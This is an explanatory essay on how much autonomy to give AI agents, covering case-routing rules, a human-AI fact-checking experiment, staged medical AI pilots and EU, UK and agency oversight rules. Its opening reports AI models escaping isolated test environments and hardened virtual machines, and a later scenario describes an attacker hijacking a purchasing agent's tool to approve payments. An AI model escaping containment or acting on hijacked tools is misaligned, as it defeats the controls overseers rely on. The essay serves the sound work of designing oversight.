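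Restricting an agent helps only if the restriction works. Anthropic found four incidents in which testers had told Claude that it was offline, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, says that OpenAI disclosed in July the first publicly known case of models escaping an isolated test environment. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames the year's failures on faulty test environments and argues that years-old security standards would have prevented them. This is a good reason to improve isolation, but ordinary standards may not be enough for the strongest models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that such models escaped even from hardened virtual machines when the company used them to attack its own defences.

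Isolation also makes a test less realistic. In Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), Dan Lahav, who runs the security company Irregular, argues that testers can measure a model's abilities only in conditions close to the real threat. A sealed test might never have revealed what Mythos 5 did. Letting agents download approved tools but not post anything would keep some realism, though testers would not see what an attacker could do with a full connection.

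### The argument against fully autonomous agents

Some researchers would rule out the most autonomous agents. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) begins with a scale of how much control people give up to an AI system. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what a program does next. At the second, the model chooses a path through the program. At the third, it chooses tools and their inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

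The next premise is that risks to people grow as they give up control to an agent. Mitchell and colleagues examined 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. An inaccurate model with little autonomy gives a wrong answer, but if it controls many steps, it can build further errors on the first. Their evidence comes from research, product descriptions and industry surveys, and does not measure how often harm occurs. The premise is plausible as a general tendency, but there are exceptions. For example, replacing a user's approval with a classifier increases an agent's autonomy, yet in Anthropic's experiment the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did.

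Full autonomy is also thought to bring a new kind of danger. As long as developers control the code an agent can use, they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code could create security breaches that its developers did not foresee, or override human control.

This premise depends heavily on the definition of full autonomy. On the scale, any agent that creates and runs new code is fully autonomous, which would include most of today's coding agents. Elsewhere, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a coding agent in a working sandbox. Under this narrower definition, their argument supports enforceable limits more than a ban on agents that write code.

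They add that the harm could include deaths, for instance if guardrails failed in autonomous surgery or missile systems. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America and people found the error by comparing warning systems. The case is good evidence for human control when a mistake would be irreversible and people have a second source to check, but much weaker evidence for human control of an agent that sorts invoices.

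The last premise is that full autonomy has no clear benefit to weigh against these harms, while semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that others expect fully autonomous AI to correct human errors, help with problems such as climate change and hunger, and bring large economic gains. They reply that people should keep some control even over artificial general intelligence. The main dispute is whether keeping that control would mean losing much of the benefit.

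### The case for autonomy

Restrictions prevent agents from doing some work they could have done. Anthropic reports that, among business customers who have adopted Claude Code, users of auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. Those users may have been more productive already, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean better software. A classifier also still checks agents in auto mode, so the comparison supports having fewer approval prompts, but not removing every limit.

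Autonomy is more valuable when a delay would cause harm. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published after the company's own models caused a security incident in July 2026, calls for safeguards that work at the speed of AI agents. Suppose an intruder is copying 1,000 customer records a minute. If a defensive agent disconnects the server within ten seconds, the intruder gets about 170 records. If it waits 15 minutes for approval, the intruder can copy 15,000. A false alarm would take a working server offline until someone reconnected it. An organisation could reasonably let the agent disconnect servers without approval but forbid it to delete anything.

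Competitors may not limit their agents. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as its own. Attackers could then use unrestricted agents against organisations whose defences wait for a human decision, and a developer that limits its agents could lose customers to one that doesn't.

For most organisations that use agents, competition is a weak reason to remove limits. The shop loses ten tasks a week and delays thirty by letting its agent write only to a copy of its database. A rival that gives its agent full rights gains those tasks but risks its whole database. Competition is a stronger reason for the companies that develop the most capable models, because one company's restraint doesn't protect the public from another company's agent. But OpenAI, one of these companies, accepts that it may have to slow the growth of its models' capabilities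 when its safeguards can't keep up.

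## Choosing which cases go to a person

A limit on an agent's permissions applies to every case it handles, easy or hard. Under selective autonomy, the agent decides some cases and a person decides the rest. The payments company did this when its staff reviewed the 150 riskiest payments and left the other 850 to the agent. To do this well, an organisation has to predict, before anyone has looked at the cases, which ones a person would decide better than the agent.

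### Confidence, stakes and reversibility

One common rule is to send a person the cases the agent is unsure about. The shop might let its agent settle any refund when the agent reports at least 90% confidence. This works if the agent's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90%.

The rule fails when the agent is confidently wrong. An agent that counts the 30 days from the order date may be 97% sure that the customer with the cracked kettle missed the deadline, and it may be just as sure about every other late parcel. Suppose the agent gets 16 of the day's 200 refunds wrong, eight among the 40 it is unsure about and eight among the 160 it is confident about. An employee who reviewed the 40 perfectly would catch only half of the errors. To find errors among the other 160, the shop would also have to check a random sample of them. *Adaptive AI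 Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how much authority to give an AI, and it treats the confidence an AI reports as separate from the trust it has earned through checked results.

Routing by stakes sends a person the cases where an error would do the most harm, however confident the agent is. For example, the Utah Department of Commerce forbids two companies' AI systems from renewing prescriptions for controlled substances, although they may renew some other drugs. Routing by stakes can miss small errors that add up. If the shop's employee handles only refunds above $50 and the agent wrongly pays eight refunds of $40 a day, the shop loses more than $80,000 over 260 working days without the employee seeing any of them. The amount can also be a poor guide to the stakes, since an $80 claim for a kettle that cracked and scalded someone may be the first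 sign of a dangerous product.

Routing by reversibility lets the agent act alone when the organisation can undo the action. But an action may be less reversible than it looks, as PocketOS's deleted backups show, and the organisation can undo an error only if someone notices it.

An organisation can combine all three rules by sending a person the cases with the highest expected loss, as the payments company did. Suppose an agent is 99.5% sure about a $100,000 payment and 80% sure about a $30 one, and the company would lose the whole amount if the agent were wrong. The expected losses are $500 and $6. A person would review the $100,000 payment under the combined rule, but the $30 one under a confidence rule.

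The combined rule still depends on the agent's confidence. If the agent reports 99.5% confidence on a group of $1,000 payments but is right about only 95% of them, the expected loss on each is $50, not $5. The company could send more cases to reviewers to be safe, but too many cases tire them.

### When a person does better than the AI

A case should go to a person only if the person will decide it better than the AI, even when the expected loss is high. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) proposes a way to measure this for decisions with two possible answers.

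An AI first estimates x, the probability that the answer is yes. If the AI decides, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). If a person decides after seeing x, they are right with probability V(x), which the organisation can estimate from earlier cases. The best policy automates a case when

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

and otherwise sends it to a person.

Suppose the shop's AI uses photos to estimate the probability that a damage claim is genuine. If it gives a claim 92%, the AI should decide, because employees who saw that figure on earlier claims classified only 84% of them correctly. If it gives a claim 60%, an employee should decide, because employees classified 71% of such claims correctly, compared with 60% for the AI alone.

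People who know the AI's estimate can still do worse than the AI, because they sometimes overrule it when they shouldn't. Someone who used the estimate perfectly would never do worse, since they could adopt the AI's answer whenever they had nothing better. Automation improves accuracy where people wrongly overrule the AI often enough.

Once an organisation has estimated V(x), it can predict the accuracy of arrangements it has never tried. This assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how it is worded or how the AI arrived at it.

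The shape of V(x) also determines what to tell people. In the experiment described below, people were about 73% accurate when they saw a probability of 24% and 79% accurate when they saw 81%. If cases were split evenly between these two probabilities, people would be 76% accurate when shown the exact figures and roughly 63% accurate when shown only the average, about 53%. Showing the exact figure is better here, but in other settings a precise AI estimate might reduce people's effort so much that a vaguer one works better.

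### Five ways to divide the work

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on fact-checking. In July 2024, 1,501 online participants each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by always following the AI.

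People and the AI did well on different statements, however. When the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, people judged it correctly 62% of the time. When the AI's estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than the AI alone. They spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated as uncertain, but overconfidence reduced their accuracy more. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI's information would have raised it by only 0.1 points.

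In September 2024, 2,000 new participants judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five policies. The expected accuracy in the table comes from the first stage.

| Policy | Statements the AI decides | What people see on the rest | Expected accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective automation with advice | Below 33% or above 69% | The AI's exact probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
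| Selective automation without advice | Below about 40% or above about 67% | The average for these statements, 57% | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide with full advice | None | The AI's exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide with simple advice | None | One of three probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide without advice | None | The overall share of true statements | 67.3% | 68.9% |

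Selective automation with advice was 2.6 points more accurate than having people decide everything with the same advice, and 1.6 points more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. But showing people the AI's probability added only 0.2 points to selective automation, a difference that could easily be chance. People received the statements the AI was least certain about, so its estimates gave them little information. When people decided every statement, this advice raised accuracy by 3.5 points.

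Selective automation also saved people time. When they decided every statement themselves with full advice, they spent an average of 44.6 seconds on each. Under selective automation, the average across all statements, including those the AI decided, fell to about 20 seconds with advice and 16 seconds without.

All five predictions were within 1.6 points of the measured accuracy. People without advice did better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI also tend to be easy for people. That conflicts slightly with the assumption behind V(x), but the main policies still ranked in the predicted order.

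### The same statements with a stronger model

GPT-4o is now far behind the best models. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol assess 5,000 of the statements, and combined its probabilities with their 2024 measurements of people's accuracy. With web search, Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time. The best policy would send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. It would be about 0.4 percentage points more accurate than full automation. Having people decide every statement with Sol's advice would lower accuracy to 83.0%.

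Out of 10,000 statements, the best policy would therefore send 1,390 to people and get about 40 more right, or one for every 35 reviews. At the payments company's rate of $3 a review, each additional correct answer would cost about $104. With GPT-4o, it would have cost about $59. Few organisations would pay $104 to correct a fact from Wikipedia, but that would be a low price for preventing a $4,000 payment error, if reviewers improved payment decisions as often.

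These results are predictions, since nobody gave Sol's estimates to new participants. People might trust a better model more, or put in less effort. Sol's real accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of its apparent errors and found that the statement's official label was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

How an organisation obtains the AI's probability also matters. When Agarwal and colleagues calculated it from the probabilities GPT-4o assigned to the words "true" and "false", the model was right 73.3% of the time. When they asked the model to state a probability instead, its accuracy fell to 67.5%, barely better than calling every statement true. An agent's own statement of its confidence may therefore be a poor basis for deciding which cases go to a person.

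If the pattern holds elsewhere, human reviewers will improve average accuracy in fewer cases as models get better. The argument for human review will then depend more on avoiding large losses and on using information that only the reviewer has.

### Decisions that are not true or false

The experiment counted both kinds of error equally, which would be a mistake for many payments. Suppose an AI is 95% sure that an invoice is genuine. Paying a false invoice costs $4,000, and refusing a genuine one costs $400 in penalties and lost goodwill. An employee would catch 60% of false invoices but wrongly refuse 8% of genuine ones. The employee would be right 90.4% of the time and the AI 95%, so on accuracy alone the company should automate the decision.

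But the expected loss is lower when the employee decides. Automatic payment loses 5% × $4,000, or $200 per invoice. The employee's decisions lose $114.40, made up of $80 from missed false invoices, $30.40 from wrongful refusals, and $4 from review and delay. Agarwal and colleagues note that their method can use a goal other than accuracy, but the 33% and 69% cut-offs would no longer apply.

The method is harder to apply to open-ended decisions. The shop can refund the kettle, replace it, ask for a photo or offer something that nobody listed, so no single x describes the case. An organisation also needs many past cases with known answers to estimate V(x). It may never learn whether a refused customer had a valid claim, and it will have few examples of a loss large enough to ruin it. The participants were amateurs judging politically neutral statements, and an experienced buyer who can telephone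 a supplier may add much more than they did.

Advice can also be less helpful when the person and the AI rely on the same evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model people who treat the AI's opinion as independent when it isn't. Suppose a supplier's letter makes fraud three times as likely as honesty, a probability of 75%. The employee reads the letter, then sees that the AI, which has read the same letter, also gives 75%. An employee who counts the letter twice will put the odds of fraud at nine to one, or 90%, and may reject an invoice that they should have checked with a phone call.

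In their model, this double counting can make advice from a weak AI worse than no advice. When the overlap is large, the best arrangement switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone as the AI improves. The fact-checking experiment was a favourable setting for advice because people's assessments overlapped little with the AI's (correlations of 0.13 to 0.20). The setting is much less favourable when an employee works only from a file that the agent assembled.

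### One radiologist or two

Routing has also worked where the stakes are much higher. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, an AI decided how many radiologists would read each mammogram, an X-ray used to screen for breast cancer. In standard practice, two radiologists read every image. In the AI group, the software gave each image a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of the same software in Norway, reports that in MASAI one radiologist read images with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10.

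An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women checked that the change was safe. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the AI group had 6.1 detected cancers per 1,000 women and the standard group had 5.1, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

Later results were stronger. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group. Radiologists had 44% less reading work with the AI, and false positives did not rise significantly. In the latest results, the AI group also had 12% fewer interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. That difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to show only that the AI group did no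 worse. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detects, was 6.7% higher with the AI. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

If workload means the number of readings, 1,000 women required 2,000 readings under standard practice and about 1,120 with the AI, so only about 120 of the women had their images read twice. But the extra detections may not come from the routing. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the AI also gave the radiologists decision support, so the trial can't separate the two effects.

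The Norwegian study shows that such a score can be wrong. The software version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening detected, but to only 45% of interval cancers. More than half of the interval cancers would therefore have gone to a single radiologist under MASAI's rule. Some of those tumours may not have been visible yet, in which case a second reader would not have helped.

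In MASAI, a radiologist still read every image, so a low score removed only the second opinion. An organisation could apply the same idea to payments by having one employee check the ordinary ones and two check the riskiest. That would protect it better against the AI's confident mistakes than fully automating the ordinary payments, but it would cost far more.

### Autonomy in stages

An organisation with a new agent doesn't yet know how often it errs or whether its confidence is calibrated. It can start with little autonomy and extend it as results come in. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

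1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. Up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions alone and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week.

The first stage is an approval gate, and the other two are audits. At every stage, the AI can choose only from approved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it doesn't treat severe acne. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires the company to follow its agreed safety protocol, and all parties must sign any change. These requirements matter because the company has a financial reason to reduce review. Subscriptions start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*), which doesn't pay for much of a physician's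 time.

If physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. At a true error rate of 2.95%, the chance of finding no errors would be only 5% (0.9705^100). An error rate just under 3% would still mean almost 30 wrong prescriptions per 1,000 patients.

If the physicians recognise only 60% of wrong prescriptions, the limit rises to about 4.9%. If they recognise all of them, the limit is 4.7% after one error in 100 cases and 0.6% after no errors in 500. These limits apply only if later patients resemble the first ones.

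A first stage with no errors is unlikely if physicians count every disagreement as an error. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. At exactly 96%, the chance of no disagreement in 100 cases is 1.7%. Two physicians can reasonably prefer different acne creams, so the reviewers need to define beforehand what counts as an error. They also need time to see the results, because a bad reaction may appear weeks after a physician approves the prescription. If 100 patients sign up quickly, the pilot could reach its second stage before anyone knows how the first patients fared.

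In another Utah pilot, run by Legion, an AI renews some psychiatric prescriptions, and its progress depends on its results as well as the number of decisions reviewed. A clinician must agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions, and agreement must then meet a 99% threshold over the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. The first threshold allows four disagreements. An AI with a true disagreement rate of 1% would pass 89% of the time, and one with a rate of 3% would pass 13% of the time. The test distinguishes these two rates fairly well, but it measures agreement with a clinician who has seen the AI's answer and may defer to it.

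An AI system can be slow to earn more autonomy. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a third pilot, by Doctronic, in which physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase when the company published five months of results. Those results came from Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has since started an independent review.

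### Moving an agent back a stage

A plan for extending autonomy should also state what will reduce it. One severe error should be enough, even if the AI's average performance is good, for instance if the acne AI prescribes a treatment to which the patient has a recorded allergy. A person should then approve every case again until someone has found and fixed the cause.

Changes to the agent or its work are another reason to reduce its autonomy, because earlier results may no longer apply. In the Norwegian study, a newer version of the mammogram software gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but was no better at flagging interval cancers. An update could also make the scores worse. The agent should therefore go back at least one stage when it gets a new model, a new tool or a different group of patients, even if nobody has seen an error. It should also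 go back if reviewers are missing planted errors, because their failure to find errors is then only weak evidence that the agent is working well.

Dixon's model adjusts the AI's authority gradually in both directions. It gives the AI's recommendation a weight between 0 and 1 and the remainder to an established method. If the AI recommends ordering 1,000 units, the established method recommends 800, and the AI's weight is 0.25, the organisation orders 850. In simulations, adjusting the weight as evidence arrived worked best when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, simply moving back towards the established method worked better. Many agents make decisions that can't be blended this way, such as whether to issue a prescription, so the practical alternative for them is to adjust authority in stages.

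Ordinary errors call for a numerical limit. Suppose reviewers check 50 random cases a week and move the agent back if they find three or more errors. If the agent's error rate has risen to 5%, they have a 46% chance of moving it back in a given week and about a 91% chance within four weeks. But an agent that stays at an acceptable 1% has a 1.4% chance of reaching the limit each week, and roughly an even chance over a year. The organisation should therefore expect to move the agent back unnecessarily at times and keep enough reviewers available to handle the extra cases. It could let the agent advance again after, say, 100 clean cases, provided the reviewers find no new cause for the errors.

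## What law and official guidance require

Utah's agreement with Nolla Health fixes how many prescriptions a physician must approve before the AI may issue them on its own. Few rules are that specific. Most laws on automated decisions let an organisation choose whether to have a person monitor the system, have a person make the decisions, or limit what the system does. But the laws treat these options differently, and some give an organisation a reason to appoint a reviewer in name only.

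### A person who can intervene

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI. It covers only "high-risk" systems, such as AI for selecting job applicants, scoring people's credit or deciding on public benefits. It probably wouldn't cover the shop's refund agent or the payments company's invoice agent.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The overseers must be able to monitor the system, interpret its output, override it and bring it to a safe stop. This mainly requires continuous monitoring with the power to intervene. Article 14 requires prior human confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts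 on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum authorities.

Oversight must also be commensurate with the system's risks, context and "level of autonomy". A provider could therefore argue that an agent that stops for consent before each important step needs less monitoring than one that runs unattended, though the duty of oversight would still apply.

Article 14 names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on the system, particularly when it gives them recommendations. That is a modest demand, given that physicians with 20 hours of AI training still scored worse when their AI's advice contained errors. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article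 sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum caseload. Mitchell and colleagues likewise criticise governance frameworks in general for listing what overseers must be able to do but including little about whether they realistically can.

None of these duties applies yet. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to take effect in August 2026, but technical standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. Systems already on the market before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A company could therefore start selling a hiring system to private employers in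 November 2027 and never have to meet Article 14, as long as it didn't significantly change the design.

### Adding a reviewer does not lower the risk category

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would prevent providers from avoiding the high-risk category just by adding a human reviewer. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which a reviewer does not change. A provider can claim an exemption if the system does only a narrow procedural task, prepares for an assessment, improves finished human work, or looks for patterns in past decisions.

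The table applies the draft's examples, some of which come from other fields, to an agent in a benefits office.

| What the agent does | Probable treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Finds the relevant law and internal guidelines | Exempt, as preparation |
| Files documents in fixed folders and marks exact duplicates | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
| Labels documents "useful" or "less useful" | High-risk |
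| Recommends granting or refusing a claim | High-risk, even if an official decides |
| Flags contradictions in an official's finished decision | Exempt, as an improvement to human work |
| Proposes a substantially different decision | High-risk |

The high-risk rules can therefore apply to some prepare-and-decide arrangements and not others. An agent that provides general material may be exempt, but one that recommends an outcome will not be, however carefully the official considers the recommendation. The exemptions also do not apply if the system profiles people, for instance by evaluating their reliability or economic situation.

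Providers can't avoid the rules by dividing the work among several agents. If one agent files the documents, a second summarises them and a third recommends a decision, the European Commission would assess all three as a single system. An agent that only filed documents could keep its exemption if it were genuinely separate and its output did not influence individual decisions.

The draft thus accepts a real reduction in what the system does as a reason for lighter rules. Its main weakness is that providers assess their own systems. It is also unclear how many agents could qualify. In the draft's example, an exempt filing system must not filter out or hide documents, but an agent that searches thousands of records has to leave most of them out. The Commission issued the draft guidelines for consultation in May 2026 and could still change them.

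### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already applies and is more about who decides. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

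Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to add a nominal reviewer. It applies if a bank's agent refuses loans by itself, but the bank can argue that it doesn't apply if an employee clicks "confirm" on each refusal. Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, that argument fails unless the employee has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

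The EU's highest court went further in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sold lenders scores that estimated how likely people were to repay their debts. A woman who was refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bank could say it didn't know how the score worked, and the agency could say it hadn't made a decision. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court considered real authority as well as formal authority.

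The ruling did not set a percentage for "strongly". According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score almost always led to refusal. But careful and inattentive loan officers can both have high approval rates. A bank would have a stronger defence if it could show how long officers spent on each file, what evidence they opened and how many planted errors they caught.

### Meaningful involvement in the UK

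The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Under the new rules, in force since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. Clicking through a queue of recommendations should not count, though the exact threshold will depend on those regulations and on the courts.

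The Act also made it easier to automate decisions openly. Most organisations can now leave significant decisions to software if they tell the people affected, let them make representations, and give them a way to obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records.

This weakens the incentive to appoint a nominal reviewer. Suppose a lender makes 10,000 decisions a year. A one-minute glance at each would take 167 hours and might not count as meaningful. If the lender automated the decisions and 3% of applicants asked for a person to reconsider, spending half an hour on each request would take 150 hours. For about the same staff time, the lender would run less risk of breaking the law and some applicants would get a proper hearing. In the EU, the lender would first have to qualify for one of Article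 22's exceptions.

### Guidance written for agents

Official guidance on agents is mostly voluntary, but it calls more directly for less autonomy. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework says an organisation should first decide whether a task suits an agent, then limit the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. It also recommends human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action, and checks that this oversight still works.

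The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents sets out ten principles. The first is least privilege and the last is human oversight. Interruptibility, the ability to stop an agent, is a separate principle. An organisation that follows all ten could not rely on a reviewer to make up for excessive permissions. Bengio and colleagues also warn that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so people may struggle to verify the oversight. They call for cautious, staged rollouts, like those in clinical trials, to study AI's effects on mental health.

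The strictest advice comes from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners in the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand. In guidance that the US agency CISA (2026) announced on May 1, they tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Organisations should increase an agent's autonomy in steps, using continuous evaluation to decide when to extend or reduce it. Until security practices mature, they should prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

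One of the agencies' scenarios shows why they don't rely on monitoring. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments with the agent's permissions. The logs look legitimate because the actions come from a trusted agent, so nobody investigates for some time. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage even if nobody reading the logs had noticed the attack.

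The same guidance requires human approval for high-impact actions such as deleting critical records, and says the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. This is somewhat at odds with the advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks, since such an agent should rarely propose a high-impact action. Presumably the approval requirement covers cases where an agent goes beyond its task or an organisation ignores that advice.

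### Which rules reward a nominal reviewer

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Value of a nominal reviewer | Value of less autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest | Some, because no detection rate is required | May justify lighter oversight |
| Draft guidelines on high-risk AI | Draft | None | Can take a system out of the high-risk category |
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Some, though guidance and SCHUFA reduce it | High if a person really decides |
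| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | In force | Little, because involvement must be meaningful | High if a person really decides |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Voluntary | Little, because oversight needs regular checks | A main safeguard |
| Joint cybersecurity guidance | Voluntary | Little, because access must stay narrow anyway | A main safeguard |

These ratings are interpretations, and courts and regulators may read some of the rules differently. The two data protection laws recognise only one kind of reduced autonomy. If a bank removes its agent's ability to send refusal letters, but employees send one whenever the agent's score is low, the agent is safer in a technical sense but the bank's legal position under SCHUFA is no better.

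### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, a technology policy scholar at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring a human reviewer can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials must be free to overrule the algorithm, and some required human input to be "meaningful".

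Green first objects that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, because they don't reliably notice an algorithm's errors or know when to overrule it. The second objection is that lawmakers who wrongly expect reviewers to catch these errors may permit an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected. The policy then gives a flawed system legitimacy without making it safer. Green also argues that such policies let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the system's faults.

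Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one for that decision at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Michigan's MiDAS program would have had trouble passing. A trial on a few hundred cases might have shown how often both the program and the investigators were wrong, before the state made tens of thousands of findings.

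A strict version of Green's proposal could delay useful systems and hold them to a standard that existing human decisions have never met. A fairer test would compare the proposed system with the current process, including its errors. The proposal also concerns government, and a private company has no public to ask for approval. A company can still adopt the central idea and measure how often its reviewers catch errors before relying on their review.

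### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the people closest to it can take the blame even though they had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the system and its makers, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

A fatal crash in 2018 partly fits the description. An Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing the road. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also faulted Uber for a poor safety culture and for doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Watching a phone was a serious failure,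 so the driver was not simply a scapegoat, but only Uber could have changed the conditions that made such a failure likely.

Users of AI agents could end up in the same position. Passi and Singh cite OpenAI's announcement of an agent in ChatGPT, in which the company assured users that "you're always in control". They argue that users can intervene effectively only if they know what the agent can do, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. Otherwise, a user becomes a "liability sponge", who is held responsible for failures that others helped cause.

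If the payments company gave its staff 54 seconds per invoice, its records would still contain an employee's name beside every false invoice it paid. A manager reading those records would think the employee was careless, even though the company had set the pace. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations assign oversight only when they also provide the time, training, authority and expertise to do it. They also call for access to incident records and an independent review, which would help show whether the employee had a fair chance of noticing the problem.

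### What a human decision is worth apart from accuracy

Green and Elish both show what can go wrong when a reviewer has no real influence. But there can be good reasons for a person to decide even when this does not make decisions more accurate. Someone who loses a benefit may reasonably want an official who can listen to their explanation, give reasons and answer for the outcome. An official can also recognise when a rule makes no sense in an unusual case. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson (2019) argue on grounds of equality that those who judge others in a democracy should be open to judgement themselves, which a machine never is.

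Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) questions whether people should have that right, since human decisions can also be biased and opaque, and people can't always give the true reasons for them. Huq would prefer a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Requiring a human decision can also lead to more errors. If an AI decides 95% of 10,000 benefit claims correctly and officials who see its advice decide 93% correctly, requiring officials to decide means 200 more wrong decisions.

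The UK's approach is roughly to let the AI handle most cases and have an official hear appeals from people who object. This protects only those who appeal, and many people never do. Nobody had appealed the about 44,100 fraud findings that Michigan reversed in its review. Some of the people accused may not have received the notice, understood it or believed that an appeal would help. People with the least time and money may be the least likely to appeal.

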